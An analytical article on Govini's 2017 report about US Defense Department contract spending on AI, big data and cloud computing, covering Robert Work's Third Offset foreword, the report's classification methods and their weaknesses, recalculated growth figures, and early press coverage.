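# Govini's 2017 report on US Defense Department spending on artificial intelligence, big data and cloud computing

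## Why the report was written and what Robert Work argued in it

Govini's *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Cloud Taxonomy* counts what the US Department of Defense (DoD) spent on these three groups of technology through unclassified contracts from fiscal year 2012 to fiscal year 2017. Matt Hummer and the staff of Govini, a data company in Arlington, Virginia, prepared it. Robert Work, who had been Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, until July 2017, wrote the foreword. The report came out at the start of December 2017, and Davenport (2017) covered it for the Washington Post on December 3 in *Future wars may depend as much on algorithms as on ammunition*. Its headline figure is $7.4 billion of spending in fiscal year 2017, up 32.4 percent from $5.6 billion in fiscal year 2012.

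The US government's fiscal year (FY) runs from October to September and is named after the year in which it ends, so FY2017 began on October 1, 2016. A contract obligation is money the government has legally committed under a contract, as distinct from money DoD has requested or Congress has granted. If the Navy commits $10 million to a software order in FY2017, all $10 million counts as an FY2017 obligation, even if the last invoice arrives two years later. A compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is the constant yearly rate that would take a starting value to an end value. The 32.4 percent rise over five years is equivalent to a CAGR of about 5.8 percent. Because the calculation uses only the first and last years, an unusual final year can change the result considerably.

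Work described the intended readers as DoD and national decision makers who had to judge whether the amount and focus of the spending were right. He hoped in particular that the new Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering would use the count as a baseline for setting research priorities in AI and autonomy. Hummer and colleagues also meant the six years of data to help predict budget priorities for FY2019 and beyond. This fits the view of Govini's chief executive, Chris Taylor, who had said in a company announcement a few months earlier that budget analyses were becoming poor predictors of what the government would do and that data science could do better.

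### Govini in 2017

Eric Gillespie founded Govini in 2011. On the report's closing page, Govini calls itself a big data and analytics firm and lists federal contractors, federal agencies, private equity firms and hedge funds as its clients. It sold them analysis of which government agencies were buying what, and from whom. It also published a yearly scorecard that ranked agencies by the value of their contracts and the health of their suppliers, according to Defense News' *Data analytics firm adds former DoD officials to advisory board* (2017).

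Parts of the report seem to be written more for those clients than for the Pentagon. One page lists more than 60 companies and universities, next to links for each technology to Govini's search platform. It includes many of the companies' stock symbols, which are more useful to a hedge fund than to an Under Secretary. The chapters name the leading contractors in each market, and the one on cloud computing describes which firms had recently made acquisitions and which had fallen behind in doing so.

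Govini openly promotes its platform in the report. Work writes in the foreword that the company's tools can track federal contract spending "down to the penny". The conclusion ends with a call for "decision-grade information" to guide any national response to China, and in the methodology note directly below it, Govini says that it creates decision-grade information. The report was therefore a sample of the company's product as well as a piece of research, though that does not make the count wrong.

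According to Edwards (2026) in *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2*, Govini took the name Air in June 2026, and it sells AI software to the military for predicting supply needs and coordinating production, delivery and upkeep.

### The Third Offset Strategy

The count covers what Work calls Third Offset technologies. An offset here means using better technology to make up for an opponent's greater numbers. Most of the foreword is a history of how the United States has done this.

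The first two offsets were meant to counter the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, which had far larger conventional forces in central Europe than the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). The First Offset armed a smaller Western force with battlefield atomic weapons. It lost its advantage when the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in strategic nuclear weapons, because NATO's threat to defend itself with nuclear weapons became much less credible.

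From the mid to late 1970s DoD therefore looked for a conventional answer. The Second Offset was an ability to "look deep and shoot deep": to find the Warsaw Pact's follow-on forces far behind the front and destroy them before they arrived. For that NATO needed a better battle network, Work's term for the whole system that links sensors, commanders and weapons. He traces the idea back to British air defense at the start of the Second World War, and he divides every battle network since then into four grids:

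- The sensor grid watches a wide area and picks out targets.
- The C4I grid (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence) makes sense of what is happening, helps commanders decide and transmits their orders.
- The effects grid consists of the forces and weapons that carry those orders out.
- The sustainment and regeneration grid keeps operations supplied and replaces losses.

One of Work's examples shows how the grids fit together. In the sensor grid, the TR-1, a modified U-2 spy plane, carried a side-looking radar that could image armored forces more than 100 miles from NATO's front lines. The plane sent the data straight to processing centers on the ground, which were part of the C4I grid. The centers worked out where to fire and sent that information to the Army Tactical Missile System, a ballistic missile in the effects grid that carried smaller guided munitions.

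NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought, so Work draws his evidence that the Second Offset worked from Operation Desert Storm, the 1990–91 campaign to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Iraq's army was a regional one, and Work claims only that the United States had a dominant lead over any regional competitor in the years just after the Cold War. He worries that Russia and China are now rapidly reaching parity in the same kind of warfare, while the technology spreads around the world. He argues that as the American lead shrinks, conventional deterrence weakens and war between states becomes more likely, but he gives no figures for how far the lead has shrunk.

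DoD responded with the Third Offset Strategy, which Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, announced in November 2014. It aimed to restore the lead through AI and autonomous systems. Work opens the foreword with a definition of autonomy from a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises DoD. By this definition, a system that can only follow fixed rules is merely automated, whereas an autonomous system can put together different courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

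The strategy keeps the battle network and tries to improve it. Work lists five ways in which AI would do so:

1. Deep learning machines in every grid. Deep learning trains artificial neural networks, loosely modeled on the brain, on large sets of data.
2. Human-machine collaboration, in which learning machines help people make quicker and more relevant combat decisions.
3. Assisted human operations, in which smart devices let an individual operator call on the power of the entire network.
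4. Human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed systems operate together, some of the latter with growing autonomy.
5. Fast, autonomous, networked weapons that can attack in cooperation and can withstand cyber and electronic attack.

The first item on this list explains why a report about AI strategy also counts spending on other technologies. Deep learning needs large data sets, and large data sets need storage, so Govini treats big data and cloud services as Third Offset technologies too. AI itself makes up only a third of the $7.4 billion. The last two items are harder to find in the count. Work says DoD must step up research in unmanned systems and robotics, among other technologies, but none of Govini's 25 sub-segments is for either of them.

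Work argues that if the military rebuilds its networks in these ways and changes how it organizes and fights to suit them, it will act faster than its adversaries, with less loss of life, and gain an "important, if not decisive, advantage". He expects the new applications to set off a military revolution, which the United States can either lead or fall victim to.

Work himself raises the weakest point in the analogy with the earlier offsets. He says the Second Offset succeeded because the United States acted first and forcefully. However, commercial companies do much of the research on AI, and its results are available to every competitor. China has similar ambitions, and its national AI strategy calls for it to lead the world in the field by 2030. Work concludes that only an equally focused effort will keep US forces from falling behind. A skeptic could argue from the same facts that if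 everyone can buy the technology, buying it will not give any country a lasting lead, and the advantage will depend on how well an army uses it.

Work partly answers this objection in the foreword by calling for two efforts. The first is a research and development program under the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the department's civilian headquarters. The second is the invention of new ways to operate and organize, which falls mainly to the military services and the combatant commands. Work presents Govini's count as support for the first effort only, and contract data of this kind could hardly show whether the second was going well.

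### Work's test and his three cautions

Work asks whether the count shows that DoD was "putting its money where its mouth is" on the Third Offset, but his foreword does not say how to judge this. It sets no target for spending or growth, and it does not compare the spending with China's or with the rest of the defense budget. The period covered is also a poor fit for the question, because Hagel announced the strategy in the second month of FY2015, after three of the six years in the count had ended. Govini's conclusion was favorable, but with such a loose test most readers could have reached their own conclusion from the same numbers.

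Work then asks readers to keep three things in mind, one of which is that the report does not argue for or against autonomous systems and only adds up the spending on technologies that support them. That is a fair description of the tables but less so of the text around them, since Work's foreword argues for building such systems quickly, and Hummer and colleagues end by urging DoD to invest more.

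Work also warns that the data cover only unclassified contracts, so they give "only part of the story". He still regards unclassified spending as a clear indicator of how serious DoD was. This assumes that classified and unclassified spending moved roughly together. If DoD shifted its most advanced AI work into classified programs after 2014, the count would understate the response to the strategy, while a shift in the other direction would make the growth look larger than it was. The size of classified spending is not public, so nobody outside government can tell which of these is closer to the truth.

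Work also cautions that Govini's categories are an initial arrangement, and that the new Under Secretary might find another way of sorting the contracts more useful. He adds that Govini's platform can regroup the data to suit the user, so the caution is partly an advertisement. But it is still important, because a total like $7.4 billion depends on which technologies someone decides to include.

### Work's own part in the policy

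Work was deputy secretary of defense from May 2014 until July 2017 (Hoffman, 2017, *Former Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work Joins Raytheon Board*). The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Honorable Robert O. Work*, a biography from his time as chair of its board, credits him with significant work on developing the Third Offset Strategy, and C4ISRNET's *DoD spent $7.4 billion on big data, AI and the cloud* (2017) says he helped launch it. In the foreword, Work attributes the strategy to Hagel and does not mention his own role.

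Work had also started the department's best-known AI program of the time. His memo of April 26, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), set up a team to turn DoD's huge stores of data into usable intelligence quickly. Its first job was to help analysts who watched drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to label data, obtain or write algorithms to detect and classify objects in the footage, find the computing power to run them, and build the results into existing military programs in 90-day rounds. It reported directly to Work, with monthly updates.

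In the same memo, Work wrote that DoD had taken "tentative steps" on AI, big data and deep learning, and needed to do much more and move much faster. Seven months later he introduced a report that measured those steps, most of them from years when he had helped to run the department. He knew the policy as well as anyone, and he had a stake in how it looked. The memo suggests that he was not inclined to flatter DoD, though anyone who wants more spending has reasons to draw attention to it.

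Work also had a formal tie to Govini. On August 9, 2017, four months before the report, Govini announced that he had joined its board of advisors, and Defense News reported the appointment the next day. The company did not say whether the seat was paid. In June 2020, Govini announced that its board of directors had elected him chairman, and Washington Technology's *Govini board elects Work as chair* (2020) confirmed it.

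Work also had a seat on the board of Raytheon, the missile and electronics maker, which elected him in August 2017, as Hoffman reported that month. Govini ranks Raytheon first in the segment for collecting and processing data, with 5.2 percent of the market. Hummer and the Govini staff compiled the figures, and there is no sign that Work helped compile them. But the report presents him only as the 32nd Deputy Secretary of Defense and mentions neither board.

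## How Govini sorted and counted the contracts

Govini built its count from records that the government publishes. Hummer and colleagues describe their source only as "public spending data", but for DoD contracts this most likely means the Federal Procurement Data System. DoD offices must report to this database whenever they sign or modify a contract, unless the purchase is very small. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions*, a background report for members of Congress, describes the database as the place where the government tracks money obligated on contracts.

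The database does not cover DoD's grants, cooperative agreements or "other transactions" (agreements outside the ordinary purchasing rules), because *Subpart 4.6* of the federal purchasing rules excludes them from its definition of a contract action. Govini does not state whether it added any of these from elsewhere. It did include grants in later years. Stanford HAI's yearbook, the *AI Index Report 2023*, includes a Govini count in which grants made up 34.9 percent of AI spending across the whole federal government in FY2022. That figure includes civilian science agencies, so it is a poor guide to DoD's share. But if the 2017 count left grants out, it missed some university research.

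### From records to sub-segments

Govini then assigned contracts to 25 sub-segments, using one saved search on its platform for each. A sub-segment is a technology, such as computer vision. The sub-segments belong to seven segments, and the segments to three categories: AI, Big Data and Cloud. A $5 million order for translation software, for example, would go into the sub-segment Natural Language Processing and count toward the segment Learning & Intelligence, the AI category and the $7.4 billion total.

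Govini did not publish its search terms or the list of contracts they returned. The links at the front of the report lead to the searches on the company's client platform, but the URLs show little more than each search's name.

The names of all 25 searches begin with "Big Data", including those for AI and Cloud, which suggests that Govini developed the AI category out of an older classification of big data. If the links follow the order of the list beside them, 23 of the names match their labels, but the search behind Deep Learning is named "Artificial Intelligence" and the one behind Data Mining is named "Cluster Analysis". Govini defines deep learning as "mimicking cognitive functions such as learning or problem solving", which describes AI in general. The $238.1 million in this sub-segment therefore probably covers many kinds of AI. Work had put deep learning machines first among his five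 uses of AI, and a reader could easily mistake this figure for spending on those machines.

The 2017 report does not explain how Govini developed its searches, but the company described a later version of the process to Stanford HAI. Its staff began with a set of search terms and then excluded terms that brought up the wrong contracts. They repeated this until the categories stopped changing, and specialists reviewed the result. Machine learning models helped sort the records. The 2017 searches may have worked in much the same way, although the 2017 sub-segments, unlike the later ones, were not mutually exclusive.

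In a presentation summarized in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that federal spending records often contain little descriptive text. Searches like these can therefore miss AI work that the records do not mention. Page also warned that agencies might rebrand old programs with AI keywords, which would lead a search to overcount AI work. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) similarly warns that vendors may add AI keywords to work that has only a small AI component. Its warning concerns a rival count by Bloomberg Government, which added up federal contracts containing any of more than 100 such keywords.

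For *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts*, CSET searched Govini's data for federal contracts that explicitly mention AI or machine learning. It found 806, worth $536 million since 2005, with more than half of that money dating from 2022. CSET thinks the total is probably too low, because the search misses contracts in which AI is one component or is not named. Still, Govini's AI category, which covers one department in one year, is more than four times as large as CSET's total. Unless CSET's search missed a great deal, most of the money in Govini's category came from contracts that mention neither AI nor machine learning. Without Govini's search terms, outsiders can't tell why those contracts count as AI.

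Even a crude published rule would have helped. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counts contracts whose description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This must miss many relevant contracts, but anyone can repeat the search and dispute individual contracts.

Later figures from Govini show how much a segment's total can change when only the sorting changes. The 2023 yearbook put federal spending on machine learning in FY2022 at $0.41 billion. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put the same year's figure at $0.88 billion, after what the editors call "minor adjustments" to Govini's classification. Govini had dropped a segment called decision science, worth $1.19 billion, and much of that money seems to have moved to other segments. Total AI spending for the year fell only slightly, from $3.28 billion to $3.19 billion. The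 2017 totals may likewise be more reliable than the figures for individual technologies.

### The figures for FY2017

The table gives Govini's values for FY2017 in millions of dollars. The segment totals are sums of the sub-segments.

| Category | Segment | Sub-segments | Segment total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI Systems | Virtual Reality 557.5; Computer Vision 492.3; Virtual Agents 98.3 | 1,148.1 |
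| AI | Learning & Intelligence | Modeling & Simulation 298.2; Deep Learning 238.1; Machine Learning 195.5; Natural Language Processing 82.9; Data Mining 48.0 | 862.7 |
| AI | Advanced Computing | Supercomputing 258.4; Neuromorphic Engineering 97.8; Quantum Computing 68.8 | 425.0 |
| Big Data | Analytics | Business Analytics 914.0; Intelligence Exploitation 831.6; Data Analytics 493.3; Data Visualization Software 183.2 | 2,422.1 |
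| Big Data | Data Collection & Processing | Extraction, Transformation & Loading (ETL) & Data Processing 243.6; Data Collection 238.5; Data Hygiene 151.5; Data Hygiene Software 50.0 | 683.6 |
| Big Data | Big Data Technologies | Data Warehouse 286.0; Distributed Processing Software 71.3; Data Architecture & Modeling 69.0 | 426.3 |
| Cloud | Cloud Service Models | Infrastructure-as-a-Service 779.1; Platform-as-a-Service 347.7; Software-as-a-Service 280.8 | 1,407.6 |
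| **Total** | | | **7,375.4** |

Govini counted $2,435.8 million in spending on AI, $3,532.0 million on Big Data and $1,407.6 million on Cloud. The total is $7,375.4 million, which Govini rounds to $7.4 billion. One sentence in the report's key findings gives cloud spending as "$1.4 million", a misprint for $1.4 billion.

Among these labels, neuromorphic engineering refers to chips whose circuits imitate structures in the nervous system, and virtual agents are systems that respond to a wide range of questions. ETL moves data from the databases where it first arrives to the ones people use, and data hygiene removes errors from the data. The three cloud services are, in order, rented servers and storage, a hosted environment for customers' own applications, and finished applications used over the internet.

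Business Analytics, the largest sub-segment, has one of the loosest definitions. Govini describes it as "data skills, technologies and practices used to gain insight", which could cover a good deal of ordinary office work. Intelligence Exploitation, the second largest, means turning raw intelligence into a usable form. Together, the two account for $1,745.6 million, almost a quarter of the headline figure. Govini calls the methods in both traditional and expects AI to change them later.

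### How much of this is AI?

Govini's AI category, which makes up a third of the headline figure, is broad. Deep learning, machine learning and natural language processing, the three sub-segments closest to what most people mean by AI, add up to $516.5 million, or 7 percent of the headline figure. Adding computer vision and virtual agents brings the total to $1,107.1 million, or 15 percent. Even this total includes some hardware, since Govini mentions gigapixel cameras and Raytheon's targeting sensors under computer vision.

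Almost half of the AI category, $1,182.9 million, is for virtual reality, modeling and simulation, supercomputing and quantum computing. Another $145.8 million is for data mining and neuromorphic engineering, which could reasonably be classed as AI or as something else.

There is a good case for counting enabling technologies as well as algorithms. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a complete AI system for DoD as several parts that must work together, including data collection, data conditioning, algorithms and computing. A count limited to algorithms would have missed much of what a program like Project Maven costs. An official planning a research budget would also want to know whether any part was underfunded.

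Most enabling technologies have other uses, and DoD would have bought many of them without any AI strategy. Govini defines Modeling & Simulation as a way to understand how a system behaves without testing it, and this does not require machine learning. The contracts it describes in this category include Navy warfare analyses and Northrop Grumman's models of missile threats. A supercomputer can train a neural network, but it can also run simulations that don't use machine learning, and Govini does not separate the two uses.

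Virtual reality, the largest sub-segment in the AI category, has the weakest case for inclusion. A virtual training ground is a finished product, not a part that other AI systems need. Govini defines its AI Systems segment as applications that use learning and intelligence technologies, but it writes that leading suppliers of virtual training, including Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, were seeking to add AI "if they have not already". Some of the $557.5 million may therefore have gone to products without AI.

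Govini could have put the enabling technologies in their own category, as it did with big data and cloud services. It later moved in that direction in the Stanford HAI yearbook for 2024, where it counted machine learning, computer vision, autonomy and natural language processing as AI, and counted microelectronics separately. The $1.1 billion is a better starting point than the $2.4 billion for answering Work's question of whether DoD was putting money into AI, although both figures depend on the same undisclosed searches.

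Govini's conclusion refers to DoD spending on "AI and autonomous systems". But Washington Technology's *Air, land and sea show continued growth for unmanned systems* (2018) reported that two months later the company counted drones and other unmanned vehicles in a separate taxonomy.

### Double counting and missing work

Govini says in its methodology note that some contracts are broad and "may be included under multiple categories". It does not say whether it splits a contract's value among those categories or counts the full amount in each. Suppose the Army signs a $10 million contract to clean up aerial images and train software to recognize vehicles in them. If Govini counts the full amount under both Data Hygiene and Computer Vision, the contract adds $20 million to the total.

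The headline figure of $7.4 billion is the sum of the 25 sub-segments, so Govini did not remove such duplicates before calculating it. Unless Govini split the value of every shared contract between sub-segments, the total is too high. If a tenth of the money was counted twice, for instance, the true figure would be about $6.7 billion. The real proportion is unknown, but the definitions leave plenty of room for overlap. Data Mining looks for patterns in large data sets, while Data Analytics examines large data sets to draw conclusions. Govini also mentions neuromorphic chips in its account of computer vision, although Neuromorphic Engineering is a separate sub-segment.

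Even a contract that appears only once can inflate the count if AI is a small part of the work, as it might be when a company maintains an entire intelligence system. Crediting the full contract to AI overstates the spending, while missing the contract understates it. Readers can't tell which error is more common without the list of contracts.

The data has a gap in classified contracts, as Work had warned, which lowers the total. The gap begins in the government's own records. Under the purchasing rules, as FindLaw reproduces them, agencies do not report a contract to the database if the required data would be classified or if reporting it would compromise national security.

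Govini's figures also leave out in-house work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government also takes on obligations when it employs people, but a count of contracts does not include their pay. For example, the figures would include a Navy laboratory's contract with a company to build a translation system, but not the salaries of the laboratory's own scientists if they built it instead.

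### The estimate for FY2017

Govini had complete data for every year in the count except FY2017. According to a note under the first chart, the final FY2017 values are estimates from public data "available through October 2017". The fiscal year had ended on September 30, but DoD releases its contract data much later than that, so more than the last few corrections were missing.

Reports on DoD contracts are closed to the public until 90 days after signing, to reduce the risk to military operations, according to *PGI 204.604 Responsibilities*, part of the department's purchasing guidance. The delay was in place before Govini did its work. DPAP's *"Call & Response" Procurement Data Services*, a web page from the Pentagon's procurement policy office archived in October 2016, mentions it. On October 31, 2017, the public could therefore see contracts signed up to August 2, but not those signed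 during the rest of August and September.

August and September are busy months for DoD contracting because much of the department's money expires if it isn't committed by the end of the fiscal year. In FY2016, DoD obligated about $298 billion on contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *End-Year DOD Contract Spending* (2017). August accounted for $26 billion and September for more than $43 billion, together about 23 percent of the year's total. If purchases of AI, big data and cloud services followed the same pattern in FY2017, around $1.7 billion of the $7.4 billion was a projection.

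Govini does not describe how it made the projection, which could be too high or too low. The simplest method would scale ten months of data up to twelve. In a year like FY2016, this would have given a total about 8 percent too low, because so much of the spending comes in September. A method that allowed for the September rush would be more accurate on average. But any method that scales up the contracts already recorded will also scale up any unusually large order among them, making the estimate too high.

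The risk is greatest in small segments, where a few orders can change the total. Advanced Computing rose 85.9 percent in this estimated year, and ETL & Data Processing rose 87.2 percent. The last contracts of FY2017 did not become public until the end of December, almost four weeks after the report came out.

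## What the report concluded and whether its numbers support it

Govini concluded that DoD appeared to be backing the Third Offset Strategy with spending. The main evidence is that spending grew between FY2012 and FY2017, at compound annual rates of 14.5 percent for AI, 8.9 percent for cloud and 0.7 percent for big data. Hummer and colleagues add that investment in AI and autonomous systems had risen steadily since FY2013, with a boost in FY2016 and FY2017 after Hagel announced the strategy. The finding that AI spending grew quickly holds up fairly well, but there is much less support for the idea that the growth was steady or that the strategy caused it.

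### Where the growth came from

Govini states the total for FY2012 but not the amount for each category. Readers can calculate these amounts from the FY2017 values and the growth rates. AI spending grew 14.5 percent a year for five years to reach $2.44 billion, so it must have been $2.44 billion / 1.145^5, or about $1.24 billion, in FY2012. The table shows the same calculation for all three categories, in billions of dollars.

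| Category | FY2012 (calculated) | FY2017 | Rise | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.24 | 2.44 | 1.20 | 66% |
| Cloud | 0.92 | 1.41 | 0.49 | 27% |
| Big Data | 3.41 | 3.53 | 0.12 | 7% |
| **Total** | **5.57** | **7.38** | **1.81** | **100%** |

The calculated FY2012 figures add up to $5.57 billion, which rounds to the report's $5.6 billion, so the growth rates are at least consistent with the headline. AI made up 22 percent of the spending in FY2012 but accounted for two thirds of the increase.

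The report's wording can make this growth look smaller than it was, because Govini often gives a yearly rate as if it were the whole increase. For example, Govini writes that spending on natural language processing grew "by 16.8 percent to $82.9 million". That is the yearly rate, and spending more than doubled, from about $38 million.

Doubts about what belongs in the AI category affect the growth figure less than the FY2017 total. Spending on the narrower group of deep learning, machine learning, language processing, computer vision and virtual agents grew from about $509 million to $1,107 million, or 16.8 percent a year, faster than the category as a whole. But virtual reality alone added about $272 million, slightly more than deep learning, machine learning and language processing combined.

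Spending on AI, big data and cloud services also grew while DoD's total contracting shrank. *Defense Acquisition Trends 2019* (McCormick, Sanders and Hunter, 2019) reports that DoD's total contract obligations fell 17 percent, from $398 billion in FY2012 to $331 billion in FY2017, in constant FY2019 dollars. Govini does not mention adjusting for inflation, so the real increase was probably less than 32.4 percent, but these technologies clearly took a larger share of DoD's contract spending. Some of the growth may still come from agencies relabeling old programs with AI keywords, as Page of CSET warned.

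### Why Big Data barely grew

Most of the big data sub-segments grew by between 2.7 and 8.3 percent a year, but the category as a whole grew by only 0.7 percent because some of its largest sub-segments shrank. This is easy to miss because Govini's chart shows growth rates without plus or minus signs. For example, Data Warehouse is listed as 0.9 percent, although according to the text its spending decreased at that rate.

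The chart gives 7.5 percent for Intelligence Exploitation, but the figures add up only if this was also a decrease. The Analytics segment grew by 0.5 percent a year to $2.42 billion in FY2017, so it must have started at about $2.36 billion in FY2012. The other three sub-segments, at their stated growth rates, account for $1.14 billion of the FY2012 total. This leaves about $1.22 billion for Intelligence Exploitation, which fell to $831.6 million by FY2017. Govini also writes that Business Analytics overtook Intelligence Exploitation in FY2017. That could not have happened if both had grown at the stated rates, because Business Analytics would have been ahead from the start.

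By the same method, Data Collection fell by 5.4 percent a year, from about $315 million to $238.5 million.

Spending on Intelligence Exploitation fell by almost $400 million, the largest change in any of the 25 sub-segments, and Govini does not explain why. US forces may have had less raw intelligence to process, or some of the work may have moved into classified contracts. Software might also have replaced some analysts, but Project Maven, which aimed to speed up this kind of work with AI, began only in April 2017.

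### How steady the growth was

The report gives enough information to calculate FY2016 spending for a few technologies as well. The table is in millions of dollars, and its FY2012 figures and last two FY2016 figures are calculated from Govini's growth rates.

| Technology | FY2012 | FY2016 | FY2017 (estimate) | Change in FY2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Computing | 245 | 229 | 425 | +85.9% |
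| ETL & Data Processing | 164 | 130 | 244 | +87.2% |
| Data Hygiene | 118 | 99 | 152 | +53.6% |

Spending in all three segments was lower in FY2016 than in FY2012, so all of their growth came in the final year, for which the data were incomplete. Spending on Advanced Computing fell slightly over the first four years and then nearly doubled in the last, which produced its compound annual growth rate of 11.6 percent.

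The claim of a steady rise since FY2013 could still be technically true, because sequestration, a set of automatic budget cuts, reduced spending across the government that year. A segment that fell sharply in FY2013 could rise every year afterwards and still be below its FY2012 level in FY2016. In that case, starting from FY2013 would make the trend look better than starting from FY2012.

Govini attributes much of the jump in Advanced Computing to a spike in supercomputing. Supercomputers are large, occasional purchases, so one year of high spending is weak evidence of a trend. Govini nevertheless expected the growth to continue. Nextgov's *Pentagon boosts emerging tech spend* gives this some support. It reported that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for DoD, had issued three procurements worth $300 million in 2017 to find ways of extending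 progress in microprocessors. However, the Army was the leading buyer of supercomputing.

The overall result does not depend on these jumps. If all three technologies had stayed at their FY2016 levels, total spending would have risen by about 26 percent instead of 32.4 percent, and AI spending would have grown by about 12.6 percent a year instead of 14.5 percent.

Cloud spending, by contrast, rose most sharply in FY2016, by 31.2 percent to $1.3 billion, which implies about $1 billion in FY2015. Most of its growth therefore came after the strategy's announcement and before the estimated year. Govini also reports a rapid rise in Learning & Intelligence in FY2016 but doesn't give the segment's total for that year.

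### Who paid and who was paid

DARPA accounted for 60.5 percent of the spending on natural language processing over the six years, partly through two large programs on foreign languages. It also accounted for 68.2 percent of the spending on quantum computing, 53.8 percent of that on neuromorphic engineering and 28.9 percent of that on deep learning. Much of the neuromorphic money went to universities and company laboratories, including the University of California, IBM and HRL Laboratories.

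The military services were more prominent in computer vision, where the Army paid for detailed three-dimensional maps, the Air Force for airborne radar and the Navy for targeting sensors. Govini says in a heading that AI "has moved beyond R&D". That is plausible for computer vision, which the services were buying for use in the field, but less so for language processing and virtual agents, which still relied heavily on research agencies.

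The leading contractors in deep learning were the small companies Aptima, Intelligent Automation, Soar Technology and deciBel Research. In machine learning, Intelligent Software Solutions led with WebTAS, a platform that combines and displays data from many sources, a description that would fit the Big Data category just as well.

In most of the other markets, the leaders were large integrators, which assemble whole systems from many suppliers' parts. Lockheed Martin and Leidos together took 32.5 percent of the data hygiene market, and DXC Technology led in cloud services. Exceptions included Cray, which sold 25.1 percent of the supercomputing, and AASKI Technology, which led Intelligence Exploitation with 15.6 percent. BAE Systems came second there with 13.4 percent, mostly for supporting an electronic warfare system. That work seems out of place in a sub-segment about turning raw intelligence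 into a usable form, which suggests that some of the searches were rather broad.

Govini names Google, Amazon and Facebook as leading AI companies, but none of them is on its list of more than 60 contractors and universities. Resellers may be part of the reason, since they sold commercial cloud services to DoD and would appear in the records instead of the company that ran the servers. Even so, the list gives little sign that DoD was buying directly from the commercial companies whose research Work considered so important.

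### Clean data and more computing power

Hummer and colleagues emphasize data quality. A machine-learning system learns patterns from its data, so errors and duplicates lead to bad results. Data from different sources also arrive in different formats. Before a system can learn from them, someone has to put them into a common format, remove duplicates, check them and fill in what is missing.

Govini warns that although cloud storage makes large data sets easier to reach, DoD would gain little by moving data there before cleaning it. It says that DoD's closed systems limit data sharing "almost by design", which makes the cleaning harder, and it presents the cloud as part of the answer to the sharing problem. Since DoD needs something like the cloud to share and clean its data, in practice it would have to do the cleaning and the move together.

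The spending figures fit this concern. In FY2017, DoD spent $201.5 million on data hygiene and the software for it, about a seventh of what it spent on cloud services. Some data cleaning probably took place under other contracts, so the real gap may be smaller. Govini cites no evidence for its claim that good data hygiene is the primary reason for the private sector's success with AI, and it notes that the companies it names also had enormous amounts of data.

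The report also says that FY2015 was a turning point, after which DoD put data quality ahead of data collection. But spending on ETL and data hygiene was still lower in FY2016 than in FY2012. Spending on the two other technologies that Govini cites as evidence, data architecture and distributed processing software, grew by a combined total of only about $28 million over five years.

Govini recommends more spending on supercomputing, neuromorphic engineering and quantum computing, arguing that advanced AI depends on computing power and that China is competing for the lead. This is a reasonable argument for prioritizing computing, but it does not show how much DoD should spend. The report also calls for continued investment in big data and cloud services, and hopes for a national plan to match China's.

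### The "glass half full" verdict

Govini describes DoD's spending as "a glass half full". This is a fair description of DoD's effort, because it was committing more money to these technologies while its total contracting was well below the FY2012 level. But DoD was already spending about three quarters of the FY2017 amount in FY2012, more than two years before Hagel announced the strategy.

DoD itself requested only $3.6 billion for the Third Offset strategy in FY2017, according to Inside Defense. Even if Congress granted the full request and all of it went into contracts that Govini counted, half of the $7.4 billion came from elsewhere. Katherine Blakeley, a research fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, used a stricter definition and arrived at only about $1 billion. She told Federal News Network in 2016 that people tended to call anything high-tech part of the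 strategy.

The boost in FY2016 and FY2017 may have had other causes. Harrison (2016) notes in *Analysis of the FY 2017 Budget* that a budget deal raised the caps on defense spending by $25 billion in FY2016 and $15 billion in FY2017. Total DoD contracting then rose by 8 percent in the first year and 5 percent in the second, according to *Acquisition Trends 2018* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Cloud spending grew much faster than that in FY2016, so the larger budget can't be the whole explanation. But AI was only one of several reasons for DoD to move to the cloud, as Govini itself says.

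The timing is also inconclusive. McCormick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that new priorities often take two years to appear in contract data. A strategy announced in November 2014 would therefore probably appear in FY2017, the one year that Govini had to estimate. A better test would compare how yearly spending on each technology changed after the announcement with how it changed for similar technologies outside the strategy.

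Even a clear link between the strategy and the spending would not show that the strategy was working. CSIS treats contract spending as an input and says judging outputs takes more patience. A contract for computer vision software counts the same whether analysts use the software every day or abandon it after a trial. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) describes the strategy's other aims, such as war-gaming, changes in personnel policy and faster fielding, and a count of contracts leaves out most of them.

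Hummer and colleagues end by asking whether the United States is spending enough on AI and autonomous systems, in the right areas and for the right outcomes. Their report was intended mainly for the office of the Under Secretary for research and engineering. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this office still lacked the detailed and timely budget information it needed to determine whether the military services' technology budgets matched DoD's priorities.

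## How the press and Congress used the figures, and how later counts differ

### Press coverage

Work and Govini gave the report to CNN (2017) first. CNN's story ran on November 29 and described the report as published that day, four days before the date given in later citations. CNN framed the report as a warning about China and Russia, and presented China's national AI plan as a new "Sputnik moment". The story doesn't include the $7.4 billion total or any other total from the count. It also describes the whole count as an analysis of government spending on AI, although two thirds of the money was for big data and cloud services.

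Work was less satisfied in his CNN interview than Govini's conclusion suggests. He said there was still "a long way to go" and that the national response was not nearly good enough. He wanted the White House to lead it. Hummer told CNN that DoD should invest more in advanced computing, the cloud and analytics. Analytics was already the largest of Govini's seven segments, with about a third of the spending, but it had hardly grown since FY2012.

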